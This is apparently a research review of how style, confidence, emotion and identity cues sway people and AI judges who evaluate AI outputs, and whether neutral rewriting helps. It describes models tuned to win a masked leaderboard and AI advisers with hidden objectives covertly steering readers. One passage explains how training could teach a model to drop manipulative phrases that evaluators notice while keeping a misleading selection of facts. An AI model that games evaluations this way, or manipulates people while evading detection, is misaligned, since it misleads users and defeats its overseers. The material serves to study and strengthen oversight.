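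Rewording a text can also fail to hide where its ideas came from. Zou, Ansari and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough*, took 12,660 human peer reviews written before chatbots were common and had three AI models polish them, expand a few of their criticisms into full reviews, or write new reviews from the reviewed papers alone. They then trained a classifier to tell whether the point made in a sentence came from the human reviewer, the AI or both. To make the test harder, they had GPT-4o remove stylistic cues such as hedges and first-person phrases from the AI-written sentences, and in a stronger version reduce each sentence to a short, plain statement. The classifier became much less accurate but could still often identify where a point came from.

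The content of the points helps explain why, since rewriting a sentence doesn't change where its idea came from. Zou and colleagues found that 83% of the AI's points either could apply to almost any paper in the field or repeated something the paper already stated, compared with 40% of the human points. Humans drew on outside knowledge, such as earlier work missing from the paper, in 28% of their points, and the AI did so in 3%.

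The study tests whether a point came from a person or an AI, which is easier than telling one AI system from another. The human-written sentences kept their original style, so some of the remaining accuracy may reflect the contrast between rewritten and untouched text. GPT-4o both stripped the style and decided which points in the AI-written reviews counted as human, so its mistakes affect the results.

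Neighbouring sentences made detection easier, because one contributor usually supplied several points in a row. The source of a long argument is therefore easier to detect than that of a short one. Some clues may also be deliberate. Popov notes that from 2026 EU law requires AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable way, and such a mark could remain in the text after an organiser removes the author's name.

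A clue that a trained classifier can use may not affect an evaluator. A classifier learns from hundreds of labelled examples, while a judge usually sees one text with nothing to compare it to. The blind judges in the story experiment showed no self-preference after the controls, even though the selections carried a recoverable signature.

Leakage of identity through writing style would matter more in a debate between different companies' models than in Choi and colleagues' debates, where the agents were copies of one model and wrote in the same style. When they gave the copies different personas, the gap between conformity and obstinacy that remained after anonymisation was about two to three times as large as without personas, though still below 0.1. Traces of a persona in the text could explain this, but so could real differences in how well each persona answered. An organiser who masks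 answers from several models could ask the judge to guess each author after scoring, then check whether the scores differ when the guess is right.

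## How confident, emotional and polished presentation misleads and informs

Hiding which AI system wrote a text leaves its style unchanged, and that style can still sway an evaluator. LMArena, a public website that ranks AI models by popular vote, has tested this on a large scale. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Because the site always hides the source, a model's reputation can't win it votes unless voters recognise its writing.

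### Length and formatting on a masked leaderboard

LMArena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, turns votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from paired contests. Each AI model gets a strength β, and the chance that model A beats model B depends on the difference between their strengths:

P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

In August 2024 the site's researchers added style to this equation. As Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang explain in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, they measured how the two answers differed in length and in the number of headers, bold passages and lists:

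P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Each z is one of these differences, and each γ is the weight that voters seem to give it. The length difference is the gap in tokens (words or pieces of words) divided by the two answers' combined length, so a gap of 20 tokens counts as 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens but 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40.

Suppose two equally strong models answer in 600 and 200 tokens, and the weight on length is 1, a value invented for this example. The length difference divided by the combined length is 400/800 = 0.5, so the longer answer wins about 62% of the time. The new equation attributes those extra wins to length, whereas the old one would attribute them to the model.

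After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, both small models, dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On the harder questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first place. Length had by far the largest effect of the four features.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is observational. An answer to a reasoning question may be longer because it works through the problem step by step, which can also make it more likely to be right. The equation would then count some real quality as style and lower the scores of models that give such answers. To separate style from quality, researchers would have to show voters the same content at different lengths, which Li and colleagues said they hoped to do in randomised trials.

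LMArena later extended the method to tone, after its researchers noticed that newer models seemed more emotionally expressive. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* adds the number of emojis and a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. The same caveat applies, because cheerful answers may also be better.

AI judges have a similar weakness. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that language-model judges' preferences did not correlate with concrete measures of whether the models they favoured had improved.

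### The Llama 4 Maverick episode

On 5 April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), reported that "an experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on the LMArena leaderboard. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, that score put it second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Many people assumed that Meta had released this version, but users soon noticed that the released model lacked the leaderboard version's expressive, emoji-filled style.

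LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, it wrote that Meta should have made clear that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that it was changing its policies. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the published answers as consistently longer and more heavily formatted than their rivals', with frequent emoticons. It also gives the ranks:

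| Version of Llama 4 Maverick | Rank on LMArena |
|---|---|
| Experimental version, without the style adjustment | 2nd |
| Experimental version, with the style adjustment | 5th |
| Released version, 12 April 2025 | 32nd |

Adjusting for style lowered the experimental version by three places, but the released version ranked 30 places lower. Either the adjustment missed most of what voters liked, such as warmth, which it did not measure at the time, or Meta's tuning changed more than style. The ranks also exaggerate the difference, because neighbouring models often had very close scores.

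Part of the high score may have been luck. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) identified 27 versions that Meta tested privately on the site before the launch, and the site let some developers publish only their best result. If all 27 versions were equally good and their measured scores differed only by chance, the best would on average score about two standard deviations above its true level. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, and they disclose this.

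Singh and colleagues also tested how much a developer can gain by training on the site's data. When they raised the share of this data in a model's training from 0% to 70%, its win rate on a test of similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They interpret this as the model fitting the leaderboard rather than improving generally. Some of the gain may be real skill at answering the questions visitors ask, but a developer who wants a high rank has little reason to distinguish the two.

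Masking kept voters from favouring Meta's model because of its maker, as intended here. But it could not stop a developer from training a model to give whatever answers win votes when the source is hidden, and length and cheerfulness are easy to add.

### What polish and length tell a reader

Before AI writing tools, clean prose and careful layout took effort, so they were some evidence that the author had taken care over the rest of the work. A language model can easily produce tidy headings whether or not it has checked any facts. Polish in AI outputs is therefore weak evidence of care, though it still makes a text easier to read.

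Length is different because extra words can contain reasons that a reader can examine. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether people benefit from such explanations. They showed 179 people answers from three AI models and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The answers came with a long explanation (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), a short one (24 to 34 words) or none.

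Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. The researchers measured this ability as the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for someone guessing. It was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. Most participants knew little about the subjects, which included physics, so experts might have made better use of the explanations.

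Explanations can help readers judge an answer when they contain flaws that readers can notice. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a preregistered experiment in which explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. But people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies, and citations were also associated with less reliance on wrong answers. Cutting an answer down to its conclusion would remove the persuasive padding, but also any contradiction that might have shown the answer was wrong.

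### How a confident tone hides errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave models hidden instructions to write either assertively or with caution and uncertainty. One group of crowdworkers marked errors in the outputs, and other groups rated their quality and how assertive they sounded. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers themselves checked 300 of the examples for each type of error.

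Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, but they missed more in assertive outputs and fewer in cautious ones. Excluding refusals, the cautious outputs contained fewer factual errors than the ordinary ones by the researchers' count, but more by the crowdworkers' count. The cautious outputs tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong, but the crowdworkers seem to have taken the hesitation as a sign of mistakes. The researchers' own judgments were not blind or independent, and the models are now very old.

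Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality were correlated at 0.68. This doesn't prove that an assertive tone raised the quality ratings, since better answers may also sound more assured. But Llama 2, which Meta had trained heavily on human preferences, sounded more assertive than the other models did at the same rated quality. Hosking and colleagues treat this as preliminary evidence that such training teaches models to sound sure of themselves.

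Steyvers and colleagues varied tone directly. Explanations opened with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and each step down clearly lowered people's confidence in the answer for all three AI models. People understood these phrases but had much less success judging answers without them. When the models explained their answers in their usual way, people's ratings separated right answers from wrong ones at about 0.6 on the same scale, while the models' internal probabilities reached 0.75 to 0.78. The internal probabilities therefore contained useful information about reliability that the usual explanations did not convey.

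A more confident tone doesn't always make an AI response more persuasive. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), 304 people rated their belief in a claim on a slider, read an AI response, and rated the claim again. The responses varied in detail and in confidence, from hedges such as "might" to phrases such as "without a doubt". Detailed responses in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs the most. Highly confident responses still shifted the strength of people's beliefs but caused fewer people to switch sides.

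Hedging also had a drawback in that experiment. In a surprising number of cases, people moved away from the AI's position, often because they had misread it. This was more common when the AI sounded unsure.

Even an answer with no particular tone can make people overconfident. In five experiments reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong, and participants could decline any of them. In the second study, some participants could ask the AI, and some earned 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one.

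| | No AI, no money | AI, no money | No AI, money | AI, money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Average confidence | 29.6 | 75.9 | 37.7 | 73.5 |
| Correct | 28% | 10% | 33% | 17% |

Access to a mostly wrong AI adviser more than doubled people's confidence and cut their accuracy by almost two-thirds when no money was at stake. When money was at stake, people consulted the AI slightly less often and answered more accurately, but were barely more likely to say "I don't know". In the last study, the advice appeared unprompted, and the share of questions people declined to answer fell from 35% to 1% when no money was at stake.

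Marcoccia and colleagues did not vary the wording, so their results show the effect of having an answer at hand, which may be larger than the effect of its tone. Their design also doesn't measure how often AI advice is wrong in practice. A neutral tone is hard to achieve because readers take a plain statement with no marker of doubt as a confident one, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025). Deleting "without doubt" from a sentence leaves a claim that still sounds certain, and deleting "may" makes it sound more certain than before. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *From 'May' to 'Is'* that models tend to make claims sound more certain when they rewrite text.

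### When stated confidence helps

Removing every sign of confidence would also remove information that people use well in other settings. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) notes that teams pool their knowledge better when members can say how sure they are. This requires speakers to be right more often when they sound sure than when they sound unsure.

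Suppose an AI makes 50 claims firmly and 50 tentatively, and 45 of the firm claims and 25 of the tentative ones are correct. An evaluator with time to check 50 claims finds 25 of the 30 errors by checking the tentative ones. If the same claims were all written in a uniform tone, the evaluator could only pick at random and would find 15 errors on average. If the AI is equally accurate in both tones, checking the tentative claims is no better than picking at random, and the firm tone gives the evaluator false confidence.

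In *Optimally Interacting Minds*, Bahrami and colleagues (2010) showed how much two people can gain by telling each other how confident they are. Volunteers worked in pairs. Each watched two brief displays of striped patches and decided alone which display contained a patch with slightly higher contrast. When the two disagreed, they talked it over and gave a joint answer. Pairs whose members saw about equally well did better together than the better member did alone, even when nobody told them which answers were right. Pairs who learned the right answers but could not talk gained nothing.

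The researchers explained this with a simple model in which each person reports how strong their impression is relative to the noise in their own eyesight, and the pair goes with the stronger report. If s₁ and s₂ are the two people's sensitivities, the model gives the pair a sensitivity of

s_pair = (s₁ + s₂)/√2

Two people with sensitivities of 1 and 0.8 reach 1.27 together, which beats either alone, but a pair with sensitivities of 1 and 0.3 reaches only 0.92, which is worse than the stronger person alone. The pair breaks even when the weaker person is about 41% as sensitive as the stronger. Below that, it does worse because it gives "fairly sure" the same weight from both people, although the phrase is weaker evidence from the one who sees poorly. When Bahrami and colleagues added visual noise for one member of each pair, the advantage disappeared, as the model predicted.

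Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, found that pairs can outperform their better member without talking to each other. He tested people separately, paired them afterwards and took the answer of whichever member had been more confident. This beat the better member overall, but did worse on questions that most people got wrong. Koriat argues that confidence depends on how widely shared an answer is rather than whether it is true. Someone who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia may feel surer than someone who vaguely thinks it is Canberra, because Sydney comes to mind so easily.

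Both failures could occur with AI. An evaluator much weaker than the AI is like the person with poor eyesight, and giving equal weight to the confidence each one states will waste some of the AI's ability. Copies of one model probably share many misconceptions, so the most confident copy in a debate may just be giving the answer that training made most familiar. Training on human ratings may also break the link between confidence and accuracy by rewarding a confident tone on wrong answers as well as right ones.

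Steyvers and colleagues tried to restore the link between a model's wording and its internal confidence. They kept only the ratings from their experiment where the two matched, such as "I am not sure" for answers the model gave a low probability. In this subset, people judged the answers' reliability considerably better. Because the researchers selected these cases afterwards, this still needs to be tested with a model that adjusts its wording from the start.

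However, participants' better judgments of reliability did not make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. They agreed with the AI 82% of the time, and when they disagreed they were right in 33% of cases, compared with 39% for the AI. Someone who learns that an answer is doubtful still needs another way to find the right one. The hospital committee could read the trial report, and a person who is allowed to decline to answer could do that instead.

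Making an AI sound less confident across the board is a poor substitute for matching its confidence to its accuracy. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes a 400-person experiment that tested three remedies: a standing disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only implied its answer. Each reduced overreliance in at least some settings, but they generally failed to help people rely on the AI when it was right and not when it was wrong.

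Masking the source also makes stated confidence harder to interpret, because evaluators cannot tell whether a "probably" comes from a system that hedges everything. An organiser who masks sources but keeps statements of confidence would need every system to use the same scale, checked against results.

### Whether emotion distorts verdicts or informs them

Courts have long worried that upsetting evidence makes jurors convict for the wrong reasons. In *Gruesome Evidence and Emotion* (2006), Bright and Goodman-Delahunty gave mock jurors a criminal case with gruesome photographs, neutral photographs or none. Jurors who saw the gruesome photographs were angrier at the defendant, and this anger accounted for the greater weight they gave the prosecution's evidence. But both kinds of photograph raised the conviction rate, so pictures may persuade for reasons other than the horror they cause.

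Jessica Salerno's *Seeing Red* (2017) came closer to isolating the effect of emotion. Gruesome photographs in colour raised jurors' disgust, and through it their willingness to convict, while the same photographs in black and white did not. This is about as near as the legal research gets to neutral rewriting, since the black-and-white versions still showed the injuries but lost much of their emotional force. The result supports neutral rewriting, although the colour of a wound can occasionally be evidence too, for example of its age.

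AI models also reason less well about emotional text. In *TEMPER*, Dokme, Reichman and Heck (2026) rewrote 900 maths and science problems in six emotional styles, such as anger and fear, without changing the numbers. Across 18 models, accuracy fell by 2 to 10 percentage points. Rewriting the problems back into neutral language recovered most of the loss, and ordinary paraphrases caused none, so the emotion was probably responsible. But the emotion was in the questions, not in arguments the models had to judge, so the same models might still see the flaws in an emotional argument.

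The case for keeping emotion rests on the view that emotions contain judgments. *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Criminal Law* (Kahan and Nussbaum, 1996) contrasts two views. On the first, an emotion is a force that pushes a person to act without thinking. On the second, it contains a judgment about what matters, which can be reasonable or unreasonable. Fear of a real danger, for example, is more accurate than fear of a harmless spider. If the second view is right, someone who reads about a terrible harm and feels nothing has failed to understand it.

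American law recognizes that emotional evidence can both mislead and inform. Federal judges may exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof. But since *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991), juries deciding on a death sentence may hear how a murder affected the victim's family. The family's grief is relevant to how much harm the murder did, but not to who committed it.

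The hospital committee faces the same two kinds of question. It should rely on the trial to decide whether the drug prevents strokes, and a moving letter from a stroke patient should not affect the answer. It must also judge how bad a stroke is compared with a serious bleed. If its members have experienced neither, they may learn more from a patient's account of losing the ability to speak than from any number, and a neutral paraphrase such as "the patient reported difficulty with communication" would remove what makes the account informative. For a fair comparison, the committee also needs an account from someone who had a serious bleed.

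Emotion is a poor guide to how many people a harm affects. In a survey by Desvousges and colleagues (1993), separate groups said how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. People seem to have responded to the image of one dying bird rather than to the number of birds. An evaluator could therefore use vivid material to judge how bad a single case is and figures to judge how many cases there are.

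### What a speaker's manner reveals about lying

People are only slightly better than chance at telling lies from truths without special aids. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of more than 200 reports on this ability. The nearly 25,000 judges were right about 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They recognised 47% of lies and 61% of truths. This is some evidence against the argument that evaluators should see unfiltered presentation because it lets them spot dishonesty.

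A judge with this record judged 39% of true statements to be lies, so a verdict of "lie" was only about 1.2 times as likely for a lie as for a true statement. If one statement in ten is a lie, this verdict raises the chance that a statement is a lie from 10% to about 12%.

Judges who tried to detect lies from silent video performed close to chance, and worse than judges who could hear or read the words. Judges who read transcripts did about as well as those who saw and heard the speaker. Faces and gestures seem to add little to what the words reveal, at least when strangers judge short statements. In many of these studies, the liars had little to lose and the judges could not check facts. Outside the laboratory, people mostly discover lies through other evidence, often much later.

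These studies support hiding a speaker's face and voice, which barely reduces an evaluator's ability to detect lies. They give much weaker support to rewriting the words. A transcript keeps the speaker's hesitations, hedges and choice of detail, and people reading it keep whatever small ability they have to detect lies. The studies don't show what would happen if the transcripts were also paraphrased in a neutral style. AI systems' lies may also differ from people's, since a model has no nervousness that could reveal a lie.

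### Manipulative wording as a warning

Rhetoric can be evidence about its author even when it isn't evidence about the claim. An adviser who invents a deadline or flatters the reader has shown they are willing to bypass the reader's judgment, which is a reason to check everything else they say. Neutral rewriting removes the flattery but keeps the claim, so the evaluator reads a manipulator's message as if it came from an ordinary adviser.

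Removing rhetoric from messages can discard a lot of evidence about their author. Suppose one AI adviser in ten is trying to steer its readers, and that 40% of those advisers' messages contain false urgency, compared with 5% of honest advisers' messages. One urgent message then raises the chance that its author is steering from 10% to 47%. Two raise it to about 88%, if each message is an independent sign. If rewriting removes the urgency, the chance stays at 10% however many messages the evaluator reads. In this invented case, a single urgent phrase is much stronger evidence about its author than what people in Bond and DePaulo's studies could get from a face when judging whether someone was lying.

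The warning is useful only if evaluators notice it. Some may, which would fit Wu and colleagues' finding that highly confident messages made fewer people switch sides than moderately confident ones. But Wu and colleagues also cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which people covertly steered towards harmful options by an AI agent with a hidden objective were much more likely to make bad decisions than people with a neutral adviser. Many of them must have missed the signs or failed to act on them. A manipulative sentence influences readers like these before they can use it as evidence of manipulation.

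A separate person or program could instead check the original for the signs, report any it contains, such as an invented deadline, and leave the evaluator to judge a plain version. This keeps the warning and removes most of the pressure, as long as whoever reads the original is harder to influence than the evaluator or has no power over the decision.

False urgency also becomes a less useful warning sign if developers or their models adapt to it. If a steering adviser learns to use it in only 5% of messages, the same rate as honest advisers, its presence no longer helps the evaluator tell them apart. Training that penalises obvious manipulation could have this effect by teaching a model to drop the telltale phrases but keep the misleading choice of facts. A clean style is therefore weak evidence of honesty, and the sign is most useful with systems whose developers have not trained them to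 avoid it.

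## Rewriting arguments in one neutral style

Neutral rewriting protects the evaluator from emotional or flattering wording but exposes them to the rewriter's mistakes. Recent experiments have measured both effects in consumer complaints, research findings, maths problems and personal stories. All of these differ from arguments, so the results may not apply directly.

### The steps of a rewrite

The organiser gives the AI's original message to a rewriter, usually another language model, with instructions about style and what has to stay the same. Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, tested instructions that could serve as a template. They require complete sentences, correct grammar, a calm and polite tone, and events in chronological order. The rewriter must also keep every fact, request and allegation, including how certain it is, without adding, removing, softening or strengthening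 anything. Someone then compares the rewrite with the original and rejects it if a fact has changed. The evaluator reads the rewrites that pass and makes the decision.

In the hospital example, a rewriter could not have fixed the AI's message without seeing the trial. Suppose instead that a second AI reports the same trial accurately but in emotional language.

| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | "Stroke patients and their families have prayed for this! In the trial, strokes hit 2.6% of patients who went without the drug and only 2.0% of those who took it, so it may reduce strokes. Yes, serious bleeding was more common, at 1.5% against 1.0%. But please don't make these families wait." |
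| Good rewrite | "In the trial, strokes occurred in 2.0% of patients who took the drug and 2.6% of those who did not. The drug may reduce strokes. Serious bleeding occurred in 1.5% of patients who took the drug and 1.0% of those who did not. The writer asks the committee not to delay." |
| Faulty rewrite | The same text, except that the second sentence reads "The drug reduces strokes." |

The faulty rewrite keeps all four percentages, so a program that compares numbers would pass it, but the change could reverse the committee's decision. Suppose the committee thinks a stroke and a serious bleed are equally bad and has no doubts about the bleeding figures. It takes "may reduce" to mean a 60% chance that the drug prevents six strokes per thousand patients and a 40% chance that it prevents none. That is an expected 3.6 fewer strokes, too few to justify five more bleeds. If the committee reads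 "reduces" instead, it expects six fewer strokes and adopts the drug.

Keeping certainty and removing a confident tone can also conflict. The first AI wrote that it could say "without doubt" that the drug prevents strokes. Under Priest's instructions, the rewriter has to keep that certainty, even though neutral rewriting is supposed to remove it. One compromise is to report the certainty as a claim, as in "The message describes the effect on strokes as certain." This shows the committee how sure the AI claimed to be and invites them to ask why.

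### A test on consumer complaints

The complaints Priest used came from a public database of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US agency that handles disputes between consumers and financial companies. Language models decided whether each complaint deserved no action (scored 0), a correction without payment (1) or money (2). The way people write a complaint can suggest their age, education or class, none of which affects whether the company made a mistake.

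GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, wrote each of 500 complaints in 36 styles and was told to keep the facts the same. The styles covered every combination of two ages, three kinds of place, two levels of education and three levels of socioeconomic status. GPT-4o-mini then decided all 18,000 versions twice, once as written and once after rewriting them in the plain style. A second system, Jev, judged the same texts, giving a probability for each remedy instead of a single answer.

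The table shows the difference in average score between styles. A positive number means that the style named first received more generous remedies.

| System and comparison | As written | After plain rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, college over high school | +0.031 | +0.002 |
| GPT-4o-mini, high over low status | +0.024 | +0.003 |
| GPT-4o-mini, old over young | +0.014 | +0.007 |
| Jev, college over high school | +0.008 | −0.007 |
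| Jev, old over young | +0.015 | −0.012 |

Rewriting cut GPT-4o-mini's education gap by 94% and its class gap by 87%. Its age gap was too small to distinguish from zero before or after. The reductions were smaller in decisions about money. Complaints in a college style won money 0.63 percentage points more often than those in a high-school style, and rewriting cut this gap to 0.14 points. The corresponding class gap fell only from 0.80 to 0.42 points. All of these gaps were small before rewriting.

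A rewriter could also close the gaps by making every complaint sound the same, so Priest checked that decisions still depended on the facts. GPT-4o-mini edited 200 complaints in two ways, adding a documented bank error with a dollar loss in one version and making the problem the customer's own fault in the other. It scored the first version 1.58 points higher on average, and 99% of that difference remained after plain rewriting. This suggests that rewriting preserves large factual differences, but the test could not show whether it preserves much smaller ones, such as the difference between "the bank charged me twice" and "I think the bank may have charged me twice."

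After rewriting, Jev favoured complaints originally written in the young and high-school styles by nearly as much as it had previously favoured the others. Jev and GPT-4o-mini read the same rewritten texts, so a rewriter that removes one evaluator's bias can give another evaluator a new one. When Priest had each complaint rewritten in three standard styles (plain, formal and simple) and averaged Jev's results, the gaps nearly disappeared, but the cost tripled.

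The main result also needs replication. Priest repeated the decisions for 100 of the complaints on a single day, to rule out a change in GPT-4o-mini between runs. The estimated reductions were 0.004 for education and 0.026 for class, and the margins of error for both included zero. The original decisions on those 100 complaints gave similarly imprecise estimates, so the small sample is a more likely explanation than a change in the model. Jev's reversal appeared again in the rerun.

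GPT-4o-mini created the 36 styles, rewrote them and decided the remedies, and a model may judge its own plain prose especially evenly. The experiment measures whether rewriting made decisions more equal between groups, but it can't show whether the decisions became more accurate, because there was no record of which remedy each customer deserved.

### What the plain style did not remove

Even when groups receive equal remedies on average, two versions of the same complaint can receive different ones. For GPT-4o-mini, the typical difference between two versions' scores was 0.147 before plain rewriting and 0.138 after, a change too small to distinguish from zero. For Jev, it was 0.084 before and 0.085 after.

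Priest's suggested explanation is that the plain version is one more paraphrase. It replaces one accidental choice of words with another, which also affects the evaluator. Averaging over the three standard styles cut the differences by 18% to 19%, partly because any average of three scores varies less than a single score. The effect on decisions about money was slight. For GPT-4o-mini, a majority vote over three styles reduced the chance that two versions received different decisions from 4.1% to 3.6%.

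Some of the original style also survived the plain rewrite. Jev rated each text's vocabulary, grammar and formality. Among versions of the same complaint, the assigned style accounted for 72% of the variation in vocabulary before rewriting and 32% afterwards. The share fell from 55% to 4% for grammar and from 70% to 12% for formality. Similar leakage could let an evaluator recognise an AI system after a rewrite by the words it tends to use. Rewriting also introduced a style of its own, since Jev rated the rewritten complaints as much more formal than the versions they came from.

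The more a rewrite changes a text, the better it hides the writer. Van Nuenen (2026), in *Voice Under Revision*, had three models rewrite 300 personal stories, then used a program to match each rewrite to its original from patterns of letters and word lengths. When the models were asked to improve the story while preserving its meaning, the program matched 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's and 1.0% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, compared with 0.3% expected from guessing. GPT-5.4's rewrites were the easiest to match because it changed the least. Rewriting does not hide the ideas, and the study of peer reviews by Zou and colleagues shows that ideas can also point to a source.

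### How rewriting changes certainty

The faulty hospital rewrite is an example of certainty distortion, which Belem and colleagues measured in five models. The models paraphrased 397 sentences reporting scientific findings or rewrote them as news. They also paraphrased 800 sentences from radiology reports or simplified them for patients.

To measure distortion, a sixth model, GPT-5.4 mini, compared each original with its rewrite, neither of them labeled, and rated which was more confident on a five-point scale. It rated each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and contradictory answers counted as no difference. The distortion rate is the share of rewrites where the model found any difference in confidence.

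| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news | Radiology, paraphrase | Radiology, simplified | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% | 37.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% | 43.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% | 49.4% |

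Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty of a sentence as to lower it. GPT-5.4 nano and Llama did both about equally often on the scientific findings, and Llama lowered certainty more often than it raised it on the radiology sentences. The changes also depended on how certain the original sentence was. Every model except GPT-5.4 nano raised the certainty of half to three-quarters of the least certain scientific findings.

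Even small changes can matter. One radiology sentence described the outline of a heart that "appears top normal in size", meaning at the upper end of the normal range. A model rewrote this to say that the heart is a normal size. A patient reading the new version would miss both the doubt and the hint that the heart was nearly too large.

These rates probably overstate how often a neutral rewriter would go wrong. People disagreed a lot about which of two sentences sounded more certain. The judge matched their average opinion better than a typical person did, but it was still far from perfect. In an early trial, a version of the judge found a difference in 13 of 100 pairs written to be equally certain. The models also had instructions to avoid copying phrases when they paraphrased science, so they had to replace hedges that a neutral rewriter could keep.

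Better instructions help but do not solve the problem. Belem and colleagues added requests to the prompts for the scientific findings, one at a time, to keep the meaning, invent nothing, and keep the degree of certainty. With all three, average distortion fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news. Only the last request removed the tendency to raise certainty more often than lower it. The remaining errors were about equally likely to go either way, but a single one could still mislead a committee if it changed an important sentence.

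Larger models did not reliably do better. Claude Opus 4.7 distorted fewer news rewrites than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, but almost as many radiology paraphrases. Setting the models to choose their most probable words, as Priest did for the rewriter, increased distortion. Repeated paraphrasing can also make the problem worse. Claude Haiku raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. An AI's message that is summarised and then rewritten neutrally could therefore lose a qualifier such as "may" at either step.

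### Removing emotion without removing reasons

The experiments by Dokme and colleagues give the best support for neutralising emotional wording, because they measured whether answers were correct. Emotional wording caused wrong answers to some of their maths and science problems, and neutralising it corrected 70% of those answers.

In one problem, a man drives at 18 miles per hour, west for 5 hours and then east for 8, and the question is how far he is from home. A small model gave the correct answer, 54 miles, to both the original and the neutral version. When the text called the hours disgusting and the speed pathetic, the model added the two distances instead of subtracting one from the other, and answered 234.

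Telling the model to ignore emotional language is simpler than neutralising the text, but of eight models, it helped two, made no difference to one and made five worse. Neutralising the text recovered at least 44% of the loss in all eight. It seems to be easier for a model to work from neutral text than to disregard emotional language.

Neutralising helps less as models improve. On one set of school maths problems, Llama 3.1 8B scored 84.0% on the originals, 78.5% on the emotional versions and 82.6% after those were neutralised. GPT-5.4 scored 97.0%, 95.8% and 95.8%. An evaluator at GPT-5.4's level therefore has little to gain from neutralising. The neutraliser also changed the mathematical content in 2% to 3% of cases, and Dokme and colleagues had to find and replace those texts.

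Their models did not judge arguments. The emotion in a maths problem favours no particular answer, whereas the emotion in a message urging a hospital to act pushes the reader towards one conclusion. Rewriting in a neutral style might therefore help an evaluator more with arguments than with maths problems, but it might also do more damage, because the rewrite has to preserve many qualifications and connections rather than a few quantities.

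Van Nuenen's rewrites show how those connections can disappear. The three models changed all 13 of the study's measures of style in the same direction, towards longer words, a more varied vocabulary and fewer uses of "I". They also used more abstract nouns, such as "situation", and fewer causal words and phrases, such as "because" and "as a result", which fell by about half a standard deviation. In a personal story this makes the narrator sound more detached. In an argument, "the trial stopped early because patients were bleeding" might become "the trial stopped early, and bleeding occurred", and an evaluator could no longer tell that the bleeding was the reason.

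Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the changes in style by 32% on average, but they still cut causal words. The instruction also sometimes made them add things. In one story, the narrator messages a stranger online because they like to keep everyone around them happy. Claude, told to preserve the voice, gave the narrator a deep and almost instinctive need to see other people doing well.

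Van Nuenen never asked the models for a neutral style. Their use of emotional words rose by 14% when they were asked to improve the stories, whereas an organiser would want it to fall. The study is better evidence of how models change prose by default than of how they would change it under instructions like Priest's.

### Why the evaluator has to trust the rewriter

An evaluator who sees only the rewritten text can't compare it with the original. If the rewriter leaves out a side effect or turns a guess into a fact, the evaluator will blame or credit the original AI for the change. The evaluator now relies on two sources they can't fully check instead of one, and the rewriter has read the whole original, including anything in it that might mislead a reader.

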